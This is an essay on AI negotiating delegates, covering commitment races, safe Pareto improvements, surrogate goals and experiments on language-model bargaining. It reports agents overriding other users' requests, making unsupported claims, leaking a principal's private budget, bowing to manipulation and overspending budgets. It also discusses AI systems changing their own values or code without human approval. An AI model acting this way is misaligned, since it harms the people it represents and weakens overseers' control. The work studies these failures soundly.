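If both sides set a floor of 0.40, the floors cancel out and each side gets 0.50, as it would without a delegate. But each side gains by raising its floor while the other's stays fixed, until the two floors add up to a dollar. The coalition therefore does best with a floor of 0.35 against a rival's floor of 0.65, and with 0.60 against a floor of 0.40. Any two floors that add up to exactly one dollar are an equilibrium, so the parties still have to settle who gets what, but they now do so when they write their mandates. If the floors total even a cent more than a dollar, there is no deal.

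Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, studied two parties who each choose a negotiator. In the main case, each chooses one whose tastes differ from its own, unless the parties' tastes are identical. One party may gain at the other's expense, but often both do worse than if they had bargained for themselves. According to Segendorff, Jones's parties divide two private goods and can never both gain from delegation.

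In Segendorff's own model, one nation gains by sending a delegate who cares less about the shared good and controls what the nation does if talks break down. When both nations do this, they can end up worse off than with no talks. The figures below come from an example with two identical nations, each with one unit of resources.

| Arrangement | Each nation's contribution | Each principal's payoff |
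|---|---|---|
| No talks | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| Principals bargain for themselves | 0.90 | 1.340 |
| Delegates bargain, but principals decide what to do if talks fail | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Delegates bargain and decide what to do if talks fail | 0.75 | 1.223 |

Segendorff compares the last arrangement to the prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does best by betraying the other but both would be better off if neither did. In a second essay, Segendorff also lets the principals choose how much authority to give their delegates. Both principals give full authority, and at least one ends up worse off than if neither could delegate. The coalition and its rival would therefore have a common interest in agreeing that neither delegate may start mining or close ports when the talks break down.

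Dutta models bargaining in which both sides try to commit. They announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side decides whether to stick to its own or accept the other's offer. Accepting carries a penalty that rises with the amount the side gives up. If both stick to their demands, they try again in the next period.

In this model, a moderate demand leaves the other side room to retreat, while a larger one can make it hold firm. Suppose the rival demands 0.65, there is no later round, and each cent of retreat costs an extra cent. If the coalition demands 0.60, the demands overlap by 0.25. The rival could accept the remaining 0.40, pay the cost of 0.25 and keep 0.15, which is better than nothing. If the coalition demands 0.90, the overlap is 0.55 and the rival would end up with −0.45 if it gave way, so it holds firm.

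Dutta finds that parties who would always renegotiate a wasteful plan agree immediately. In other equilibria, the parties make extreme demands, soften them over time, and agree only after a delay. A delegate that can never lower its demand could not do this. When the penalty for conceding is very large for both sides, the division depends on how their penalties compare and on how patient they are. If both sides double their penalties, neither gains.

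### The race to commit

Each side has a reason to hurry, because the first to commit can win the larger share. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who choose only by expected consequences are especially vulnerable to this pressure. They will threaten others whenever they expect to gain from it and give in whenever they expect resisting to be worse, so whoever commits first can control what the others do. Each agent benefits from committing sooner, even though all of them would do better if they learned more first.

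Being first in this race depends on how much each side knew about the other's commitments when it chose its own, not just on who committed earlier. A delegate that commits on Friday without knowing what its rival did on Monday has not adapted to the rival's demand, so the two will clash if their demands are incompatible.

Good intentions do not prevent such clashes. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. When they meet years later, they go to war because one defines fairness by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

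The difference between two such standards can be small. Suppose the two sides are dividing a dollar and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The rival is risk-neutral, while the coalition is cautious and values x dollars at √x. The Nash solution gives the rival about 67 cents, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the coalition about 38 cents. If each side commits to the standard that suits it better, their demands total about $1.05, and a disagreement over five cents leaves both with nothing.

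Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to avoid this by making better commitments, because the pressure to move early may lead them to commit before they have thought enough to see the danger. He answers the objection that ruinous threats are fairly rare in human society by saying that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. But he isn't certain that the problem will be serious.

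The pressure to commit early is worst for a principal that wants time to work out its values. A rival with settled values learns nothing more about what it wants by waiting, so it loses little by committing early. The undecided coalition has to choose between committing to a guess about its values and letting its rival commit first.

Suppose only one of two goods will matter to the coalition, and it doesn't yet know which. If it commits now, it guesses correctly with probability p and gets 60 units of the good that matters. Otherwise it gets nothing, so it can expect 60p units on average. If it waits until it knows, the rival commits first with probability h and leaves it 40 units. Otherwise it gets 60, so it can expect 60 − 20h. Even if the rival is certain to commit first when the coalition waits, the coalition should commit now only if p is above two thirds.

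The answer changes if the side that commits first gets 80 and the other gets 20. Waiting is then worth 80 − 60h. If the coalition's guess is no better than a coin toss, committing now is worth 40, so the coalition should commit now whenever h is above two thirds. An undecided principal therefore has a strong reason to limit how much anyone can win by going first, even if the limit applies to its own delegate. This calculation leaves out the risk that both sides commit, which is a further reason to wait.

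### Making an unfair demand unprofitable

In reply to Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, argued that commitment races trap only agents who respond badly to commitments. In his example, two people are dividing $10, and one thinks $5 each is fair. If the other demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing, the person who wants an even split accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, no matter who committed first, so the person making it would have done better by asking for $5.

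The same rule works for any excessive demand. Someone who asks for $8 should get it slightly less than 5/8 of the time, and someone who asks for $9 slightly less than 5/9 of the time. Small disagreements about fairness then cause only occasional failures, whereas two rigid demands of 60 always fail. But refusing some of the time costs money if the other side makes the demand anyway. A person facing a demand for $6 gets about $3.33 on average, compared with $4 if they always gave in.

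Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on whether the other side knew about the policy when it committed. A stricter policy is never to give in to threats. According to a comment in an online discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, it would be irrational to threaten someone known to have this policy, but the threatener may have committed earlier, expecting a different response. The same problem applies to random refusal. The other side may also have its own idea of a fair division and refuse offers at random to enforce it.

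Random refusal seems well suited to an undecided principal because it depends mainly on what a demand is worth to the rival. Even without knowing whether it values metal or the ecosystem, the coalition could tell that the rival's demand of 65 percent is more than half. If it considered an even split fair, it would accept that demand with a probability slightly below 50/65, or about 77 percent.

But the coalition's values affect what counts as fair. If an undisturbed seabed turns out to be worth 0.40 to it, the Nash solution gives the rival only 0.30, and the coalition should accept the demand less than 46 percent of the time. If the coalition gets nothing without a deal but the rival could earn 0.30 by mining on its own, the Nash solution gives the rival exactly 0.65, so the demand is fair. The coalition could still use an even split as a simple convention, as long as it could defend that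 convention to its members and the rival.

The coalition would also have to go through with a refusal. If it draws a number that means rejecting the rival's offer and losing 0.35, its members will want to draw again. The policy therefore requires a commitment, but a much simpler one than sending a delegate that bargains for a particular good. The coalition could publish a schedule of acceptance probabilities and let a public lottery, which neither side controls, determine whether it may sign.

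Requiring members' approval could have a similar effect without a lottery, but only if the chance of rejection rises steeply enough with the size of the rival's demand.

### Commitments that respond to each other

AI delegates might also be able to make conditional commitments, which depend on what the other side has committed to. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced a formal model of this in 2004, called the program game. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. In the prisoners' dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both submit it, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program.

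Delegates can clash even when they can read each other's programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Each assistant's principal gets 3 from meeting at its own preferred time and 1 from meeting at the other principal's. A third time is worth 1 to each, and choosing different times leaves both with nothing. One possible program insists on its own principal's preferred time but gives way to a program that can never yield. If each side expects the other to submit this flexible program, each does best to submit one that never yields. The two programs then choose different times, so the meeting does not happen.

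DiGiovanni's essay *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) builds on program games but drops the assumption that both sides choose their programs at the same time. It divides bargaining into two phases. The second, called the bargaining phase, begins when each side knows which single program the other has committed to. The programs then exchange demands, along with plans for what each side will do if the talks fail. They divide the resource if the demands are compatible and carry out those plans if they aren't.

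Most of the strategy happens before that. At any time in the earlier phase, each AI can commit to restrictions on the program it will use, open or close a channel that reveals the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. Its program can be conditional. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

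The earlier phase also allows partial commitments, which settle some features of the program and leave the rest for later. An AI might commit to treating both sides impartially, or leave the remaining decisions to a successor with a particular goal. A mandate that fixed only the size of the coalition's share would also be a partial commitment. The coalition would still face pressure to commit early, but only on the part of the mandate it was ready to decide.

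Closing the channel could also give the coalition more time to deliberate. If the rival knows that the coalition won't look at new commitments until it has finished deliberating, the rival gains less by rushing to make one. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, because the other side may close its channel as well. The coalition could finish deliberating, commit to demanding half the zone, and discover that its rival had long ago committed to demanding 65 percent.

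The model does not assume that the two sides will reach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information, and leaves out third parties and the choices of human developers. Even under these favourable assumptions, the sides can commit to incompatible demands.

### Making a clash less harmful

Parties that cannot be sure of avoiding a clash can try to make it less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, study principals who trust their delegates' skill but do not know how they will play. The principals look for a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the delegates would have played under the old instructions. This can help parties that cannot agree on what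 is fair, because they don't have to choose a division.

In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties expect to fight over territory. They could instead instruct their delegates to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. Each side keeps the same chance of getting the territory, and both avoid the destruction of war. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a related arrangement simulated conflict, because the parties accept the result of a simulated war. It mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

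Reducing the harm from a clash can backfire if it encourages the parties to demand more. Suppose again that each side may insist on 60 of the 100 units, but that a clash now leaves each with 30 instead of nothing. Committing is less dangerous, so in the mixed equilibrium each side commits 50 percent of the time instead of 20. A quarter of the talks end in a clash, and each side expects only 45 units.

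| | How often each side commits | Talks that end in a clash | What each side expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clash leaves both with nothing | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| A clash leaves each with 30, and both sides adjust | 50% | 25% | 45 |
| A clash leaves each with 30, and both sides commit as often as before | 20% | 4% | 49.2 |

The parties gain only if they keep bargaining as though they would still lose everything in a clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk has proposed two versions of this requirement. Participation independence requires a party to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part in the arrangement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known of that refusal in advance. A party that demands 60 percent whether or not the other side takes part meets the first condition, but it fails the second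 if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known the other side would refuse. The center has not settled which condition other parties would insist on.

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement uses a surrogate goal. A party gives its delegate an extra goal that the party itself doesn't care about, so that opponents will threaten that goal instead of something the party values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a blog post the next year.

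Suppose the rival threatens to dump mining waste on a reef, which would leave the rival 5 units worse off. The coalition designs its delegate to object just as strongly to the rival painting a certain barge purple, which would leave the rival 4 units worse off. The delegate is equally likely to give in to either threat, so the rival prefers to threaten to paint the barge. If the delegate refuses, the rival paints the barge and the reef is unharmed. The rival has lost no bargaining power and is 1 unit better off than if it had dumped the waste.

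The delegate has to respond to threats against the barge almost exactly as it would to threats against the reef. If it cared too little about the barge, the rival would go back to threatening the reef, and if it cared too much, the rival could extract larger concessions. The coalition can set this up while undecided about how much the reef is worth, because the mandate already determines how the delegate would respond to a threat against the reef.

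### What these improvements assume

An arrangement that makes both sides better off may fail if neither wants to propose it, or if they propose different ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this with programs that renegotiate. Each side's program makes its original demands, and if the two sets of demands clash, it checks whether both programs will accept the same improvement. In the meeting example, the assistants would move to the third time slot, and each principal would get 1 instead of nothing.

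To avoid a new dispute over which improvement to choose, each program can name a set of outcomes it would accept, depending on what the other program offers. Each side can safely include outcomes that leave the other side no better off than it would be if it conceded completely, because such outcomes give the other side no reason to bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each side is willing to use such a program and gets at least as much as it would from the efficient outcome it likes least. For example, if the only efficient divisions are 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60, each side gets at least 40 units. But if conceding completely would leave a party with nothing, the guarantee helps that party only when conflict would be worse than getting nothing.

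The result assumes that both sides choose their programs independently, and that each can read the other's code well enough to know how it would have responded to different programs. It also assumes each side believes that its own willingness to renegotiate will not make the other bargain harder. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk adds that the programs need revising, because the published version offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

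Some newer proposals require less transparency. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that a court or other outsider could check afterward. In one example, two parties play a symbolic version of their dispute, called a token game, after agreeing to turn each symbolic outcome into real actions. A result worth v to a party in the original dispute is worth 0.6v + 2 under this agreement, so an outcome worth 0 becomes worth 2, and one worth 3 becomes worth 3.8. The players still have the same reasons to choose each action, but every likely result is better for both. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) extends token games by letting the parties make joint binding commitments before they play.

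A token game cannot improve on a division that is already efficient. If one side would otherwise get 60 units and the other 40, no rearrangement can give both more. These methods are useful where the parties expect to waste something, for example by sending warships to the zone or by mining quickly to establish a claim.

An undecided coalition also has to check that an apparent improvement is better under every set of values it might adopt. If nobody would mine after talks broke down, replacing that outcome with a lottery for mining rights would help a coalition that cares only about metal but harm one that cares about the ecosystem. An agreement that neither side will damage the seabed to pressure the other should be acceptable under either set of values.

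### How a hasty mandate rules them out

A badly written mandate can prevent a delegate from accepting a safe Pareto improvement. Suppose the coalition hurriedly orders its delegate to reject any proposal that doesn't give the coalition 60 percent of the zone. The rival gives its own delegate the same order, then suggests that both sides replace a destructive conflict with a simulated one. Both would benefit, but the coalition's delegate has to refuse because the proposal doesn't guarantee 60 percent.

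Safety rules can have the same effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve a surrogate goal, the AI could not adopt one. The center suggests letting the AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval when it cannot reach any human. This exception would need narrow wording, or a delegate could use it to justify other changes to its values.

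The order of decisions may matter as well. If the coalition fixes its demands first and gives its delegate a surrogate goal later, the rival may suspect that the coalition demanded more because it expected the surrogate goal to protect it. If the coalition adopts the surrogate goal first, whoever sets the demands will have a stake in any threats that follow. The coalition therefore has a reason to decide how it will handle a clash before it decides how much to demand, even if it is in a hurry to do both.

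The coalition could write a short clause that lets its delegate replace a destructive fallback with a less destructive one, as long as the delegate keeps its original demand and the change leaves neither the metal nor the ecosystem worse off. This clause would give the rival no reason to expect a lower demand, unlike a general permission to compromise.

Current AI systems may not suggest such a clause themselves. In April 2026, the center reported that models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background. It plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones.

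### Mediating the choice of delegates

The parties could also ask a mediator to influence which delegates they send. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of an AI agent as a separate game played before the agents meet. In one invented example, two parties choose between expensive and cheap bargaining models, and one of them can also add a tool that improves its bargaining position. When each party makes the best choice for itself, both get a payoff of 3.90. If both used the expensive models without the tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23.

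A mediator that banned the tool would raise the total from 7.80 to 8.47. Both parties would choose cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85, so the party that lost its tool would be slightly worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that mediators could limit themselves to changes that harm nobody, or weigh fairness alongside the total.

They also analyse results from simulated negotiations among 13 language models, most of which are now well out of date. Each party chooses a model to bargain for it. Restricting both parties to a selected group of Google's Gemini models raised their combined payoff by about 11 percent. Recommending particular pairs of models and giving vouchers to parties that followed the recommendation raised it by about 30 percent. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original combined payoff.

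The same methods could keep both sides from demanding 60. A mediator could fine any party that sends a committed delegate more than 10 units. Neither would then gain by sending one, so they would split the 100 units evenly and the mediator would never collect the fine. The seabed coalition would have more time to deliberate, since its rival could no longer profit by committing first.

A mediator without the power to fine anyone could toss a coin to decide which side may send a committed delegate. The winner gets 60 and the loser 40. The winner has no reason to give up its delegate, and the loser would get 0 instead of 40 if it sent one too. The talks never fail, and each side expects 50 before the toss, compared with 48 when they choose independently.

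The coin toss works only if neither side has already committed and both expect the other to accept the result. A rival that expected to commit first would prefer a certain 60 to the toss. The International Seabed Authority could propose a coin-toss rule to its members, but the United States is not a member.

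## What experiments with human and AI delegates show

The case for committed delegates rests mostly on models in which everyone follows their incentives and draws the right conclusions from what they see, but real delegates may do neither. Researchers have tested people as delegates for more than two decades, and language models more recently. These experiments usually involve small sums and principals who know what they want.

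### Delegates and the division of gains

In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. In *Strategic Delegation* (2001), Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy let people play through delegates and found that proposers who used one kept more. One explanation is that responders hesitate to refuse a low offer because refusing would also punish the delegate, who may not be to blame for it. A proposer with an AI delegate probably could not count on that sympathy.

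Delegates can also fail to reach deals that would benefit their principals. In *Bargaining Through Agents* (2000), Andrew Schotter, Wei Zheng and Blaine Snyder found that agents missed a larger share of mutually beneficial deals than people who bargained face to face did.

*Choose Your Agent* tested AI delegates with 243 people in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours, whose values were private and differed between players. The players proposed swaps over nine turns, and each kept whatever their chips had gained in value by the end. Every group played three games with help from the same language model, which suggested moves in one game, commented on moves the player had drafted in another, and could move for the player in the third.

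Only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. The evidence that individuals gained by delegating is only suggestive. Other people's delegates also raised the gains of players who acted without help, by 21.6 percent. The delegates proposed better swaps than people did, which gave everyone better trades to choose from. When the model only gave advice, people often changed or ignored it, and their trades drifted back towards those people make without help.

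These delegates did well by finding trades rather than by holding out for a larger share, and players could take back control at every turn, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about commitment. But it suggests that the seabed coalition's rival might have a reason to welcome a capable delegate, if the delegate found ways to protect the ecosystem without the rival giving up much metal.

A group may do worse if each member sends a separate delegate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks for simulated users, such as placing a group food order. In all four settings, groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted.

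This is a reason for the coalition's members to send a single shared delegate. It doesn't contradict *Choose Your Agent*, which compared delegates with people acting for themselves, not with a shared delegate. When agents shared a budget, Paliskara and colleagues got better results by appointing a team leader and stating the priorities clearly. An undecided coalition could appoint a leader more easily than it could state clear priorities.

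### Telling a delegate to be tough

The easiest way to make an AI delegate tough would be to tell it to bargain hard. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Each person had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. The agents then traded without checking back with them. In the market whose results counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

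Some employees asked for a friendly approach, while others wanted their agents to start with very low offers. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on selling prices. They also did not significantly change the chance of a sale or the prices buyers paid.

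The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus agents got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same person sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $38 with a Haiku agent and $65 with an Opus agent.

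The evidence on instructions is weaker than the evidence on models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but let people choose their own instructions. With only 69 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect. The instructions were private, which in theory often makes toughness ineffective. And "bargain hard" tells an agent how to negotiate without setting a floor below which it should refuse.

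A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), removed the first of these weaknesses. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times, changing the models and the instructions itself. The model still affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

Instructions had a much larger effect when they contained a number that both sides knew. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the number of units to supply and the total payment, and only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The researchers compared the results with an equilibrium in which both sides update their beliefs correctly as offers arrive.

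The prompts told each side how much value it and its opponent would lose with every round of delay. These numbers explained 90 percent of the variation that the design could account for in the split. A principal can delegate strategically by giving its delegate a different number from the one that describes its own situation. Liang and Xu found that a well-chosen number raises what the principal actually earns, although the best choice depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling.

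A simpler bargaining game shows why patience is worth so much. Two sides take turns to make offers, and a deal loses part of its value each round. If a fraction δ₁ of the value survives each round for the side that goes first, and δ₂ for the other, theory gives the first side a share of

(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both fractions are 0.9, the side that goes first gets about 0.53. If the coalition goes first with a delegate programmed to act as though 0.95 survived each round, and the rival knows this, the coalition's share rises to about 0.69. In theory the two sides agree at once, so the coalition loses nothing by exaggerating.

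The AI agents in Liang and Xu's study took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium, and the delay destroyed between 21 and 34 percent of the value the parties could have had. The following figures show what the two shares would be worth to the coalition if agreement came later and the coalition really lost a tenth of the value each round.

| Round in which the parties agree | Honest delegate | Delegate programmed to be more patient |
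|---|---|---|
| First | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Third | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Fourth | 0.38 | 0.50 |

If a delegate's exaggeration delayed agreement until the third round, the coalition would earn only about three cents more than with an honest delegate that agreed at once. If agreement was delayed until the fourth round, the coalition would earn less than with the honest delegate.

A stubborn delegate can lose even more if it keeps holding out when it should stop. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against a seller with an unyielding persona and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached a deal with this seller in only 6.64 percent of negotiations. If the possible gains were similar each time, even a seller that took all the gains from every deal would have collected less than 7 percent of what was available.

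A buyer trained to negotiate made deals with the same seller more often, and its score for the surplus it won was nearly four times GPT-5.4's. So a stubborn persona can block deals with most opponents and still concede to a skilled one. A principal that wants a firm minimum would do better to enforce it in software and let the delegate be flexible above it.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, says the agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warmer agents got better results against other AI agents, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. A delegate can be friendly and still refuse anything below 60 percent, so this is evidence more about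 the tone of a refusal than about whether refusing helps.

Liang and Xu add that the strategy in the prompt was a central influence on results in the competition. The competitors designed their prompts to win a tournament, while many of Anthropic's employees just described how they wanted their agent to behave, which may explain why the two sets of findings seem to conflict. One employee asked his agent to play a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) is therefore better evidence of what careful prompting can achieve, while Project Deal is better evidence of the results ordinary users get.

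A stronger model doesn't always win a larger share either. When the best models from different companies bargained with each other, Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27 percent of the surplus as a seller, despite being highly capable, while Google's Gemini kept 48 percent as a seller and won 67 percent as a buyer. The stronger model did do better within OpenAI's range, where replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. A coalition choosing a delegate should therefore test it in the role it will play, against the kind of model its rival is likely to send.

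Whether the agents could converse also affected the split. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer against a copy of itself rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent. With Google's stronger models, the same change favoured sellers. Banning conversation can therefore help either side, so a party that does it to stop a rival from talking its delegate out of a position may end up helping the rival.

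Yale University has announced another large comparison, of five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations. The announcement named neither the models nor the winner (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026), so it doesn't yet help to choose between these explanations.

### Learning tastes and representing undecided values

A delegate can bargain well and still pursue the wrong things. In Project Swap, each participant talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and separately ranked ten books. When Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's, the two matched on which book was better for 61 percent of pairs.

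Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agents agreed with their owners on about 27 of them, compared with 22 or 23 for an agent guessing at random. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

An accuracy of 61 percent may be enough for exchanging books but not for betting on one of two goods. In the earlier example, concentrating on one good did better than securing a minimum of both only if the delegate's guess had more than a 62.5 percent chance of being right. The figures in that example are invented, so it is a coincidence that 62.5 is close to 61. But an agent that is right about three times in five should usually protect more than one possibility.

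In Project Deal, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It judged his taste very accurately but missed that he didn't need a second one. A coalition's delegate could make the same kind of error by winning more and more metal for members who wanted only enough for their own industries.

A longer interview could correct errors like these because the participants already had preferences that the agent could discover, whereas a coalition still arguing about the seabed has no final ranking.

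Suppose the delegate must rank pairs of outcomes, and the coalition will eventually reverse its present view on 30 percent of them. A delegate that knows today's ranking perfectly will match the final one on 70 percent of pairs. If it matches today's ranking on only 61 percent, and its errors have nothing to do with the later reversals, it will match the final ranking on

0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.3 ≈ 54 percent.

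Better interviews can raise its score from 54 to 70 percent. The rest depends on deliberation that hasn't happened yet.

A delegate might even do harm by pressing for a definite answer too soon. Members asked to choose between revenue and an undisturbed seabed may pick one just to finish the interview, and then feel bound to defend it. A good interviewer of an undecided principal would find out which questions are still open and which outcomes would be hard to reverse. Matching pairs of books doesn't test this ability, because the agent isn't scored on recognizing that someone is undecided.

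The coalition also has to decide who will give the interview. Liang and Xu describe a 2025 study in which Imas and colleagues kept the model the same and let different people write its prompts. The agents' results amplified the differences between those people. If officials from the mining ministries write the coalition's prompt, the delegate may favour metal more strongly than the coalition does, or even more strongly than the officials would in person.

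### Loyalty under pressure

Even a delegate that understands its principal may sign a bad deal. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement in 98.9 percent of negotiations, but the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-tier models and zero for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend a software check on profits before a weaker model may sign anything.

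*The art of the automated negotiation*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a small example of what such a check would prevent. A buyer hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, but the buyer's agent got a discount and then agreed to $900. In the same study, weaker seller agents made up to 14 percent less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents.

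A stubborn opponent seems to make this worse. Against the unyielding seller in the reinforcement-learning study, a small Qwen model reached a valid deal in 0.2 percent of negotiations and went over its budget in about 15 percent. GPT-5.4 never went over its budget. If a coalition sent a weak model to negotiate with a committed rival, its own agent might break its commitment before the rival did.

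Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, studied two other ways a delegate can fail its principal. It can give away information the opponent will use, or let the opponent's misleading claims change its decision. Their benchmark contains 10,298 examples from settings such as bargaining, complaints and financial advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. In the financial-advice scenarios, it changed its recommendations in response to fabricated endorsements and false urgency, even though it had information about how much cash the user needed to keep available.

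To measure leaks, Huang and colleagues give each private fact a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to how much harm its disclosure could do. A second model, playing the opponent, reads the agent's reply and tries to work out the facts. For example, suppose a tenant's agent must protect a budget (weight 3), a moving date (weight 2) and a preference for one neighbourhood (weight 1). If its reply gives away the budget completely, a third of what there is to know about the moving date, and nothing about the neighbourhood, its leakage score is

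(3 × 1 + 2 × 0.33 + 1 × 0)/6 = 0.61.

They then train agents by rewarding progress on the task, scored from 0 to 1, minus half the leakage. A reply that leaked this much but made full progress would receive about 0.70, while one that leaked nothing and made two thirds of the possible progress would receive 0.67. The default reward would therefore be slightly higher for the reply that gave away the budget. In practice, such a reply would often have a lower progress score, because agents lose marks for accepting unfavourable terms.

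The training cut leaks by 31 to 44 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter models, measured on single replies. Progress on tasks also rose by up to 11 points, so the agents weren't protecting secrets just by refusing to help. They also got better at choosing the correct option despite manipulation, by up to 29 points. These models are small, and they trained against an opponent that never learned from its failures, whereas a real rival would. But the results suggest that developers can reduce AI negotiators' tendency to reveal their principal's limit.

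The training for resisting manipulation would be harder to use for an undecided principal. The researchers determined the correct decision for each example in advance, based on the user's preferences and sources the user had authorized. The agent earns the reward for making that decision, whatever else the opponent tells it. But the coalition may want to change its mind if the rival shows it good evidence that seabed life recovers quickly.

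The training would suit a coalition that applied any change of mind only to later negotiations. Its delegate would ignore the rival's evidence when deciding whether to keep to the floor, but would pass that evidence to the members. The members would still need an independent way to check the evidence, because the rival would know that they would see everything it submitted.

People may not notice when their delegate serves them badly. After Project Deal, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, although the Haiku agents got worse prices. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their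 Haiku results. If all 28 had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

The employees knew what their belongings were worth to them and still didn't notice a difference of about an eighth of the average price. A coalition with undecided values would find such a difference harder to detect, because it couldn't say what a good result would have been. It could at least simulate the negotiation with several models before the real talks and look for results that were worse on every measure the members might come to care about.

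A delegate could also be too loyal, if it deceived or exploited the other side to get a better deal. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the other party. A lawyer may refuse an offer on a client's instructions but may not lie about the facts. A rival is more likely to believe a delegate's floor if it knows the delegate works under a similar rule.

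### Mandates that no experiment has tested

None of these experiments tested the arrangement the coalition is considering. Project Deal came closest to a mandate without recall, since nobody could instruct an agent after trading began. (Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way.) But the experiment had no comparison group whose members could recall their agents. The agents could also lower their prices at any time. Half of all items sold for $12 or less.

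None of the experiments gave principals time to change their values. *Choose Your Agent* assigned each player a fixed private value for every colour of chip, and Liang and Xu gave their agents a fixed formula for profit. Neither design could show whether a delegate was still useful after its principal's values had changed.

Researchers could adapt the chip game to test this. One player would write a mandate for a delegate before the talks and learn only halfway through them which colour of chip counts. The researchers would randomise whether that player could recall the delegate, and whether the other side could see both the mandate and the recall rule. If the theory is right, visible mandates without recall should win the largest shares, but should also do the most damage when the mandate favours the wrong colour. Recall should prevent some of that damage but encourage the other side to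 wait.

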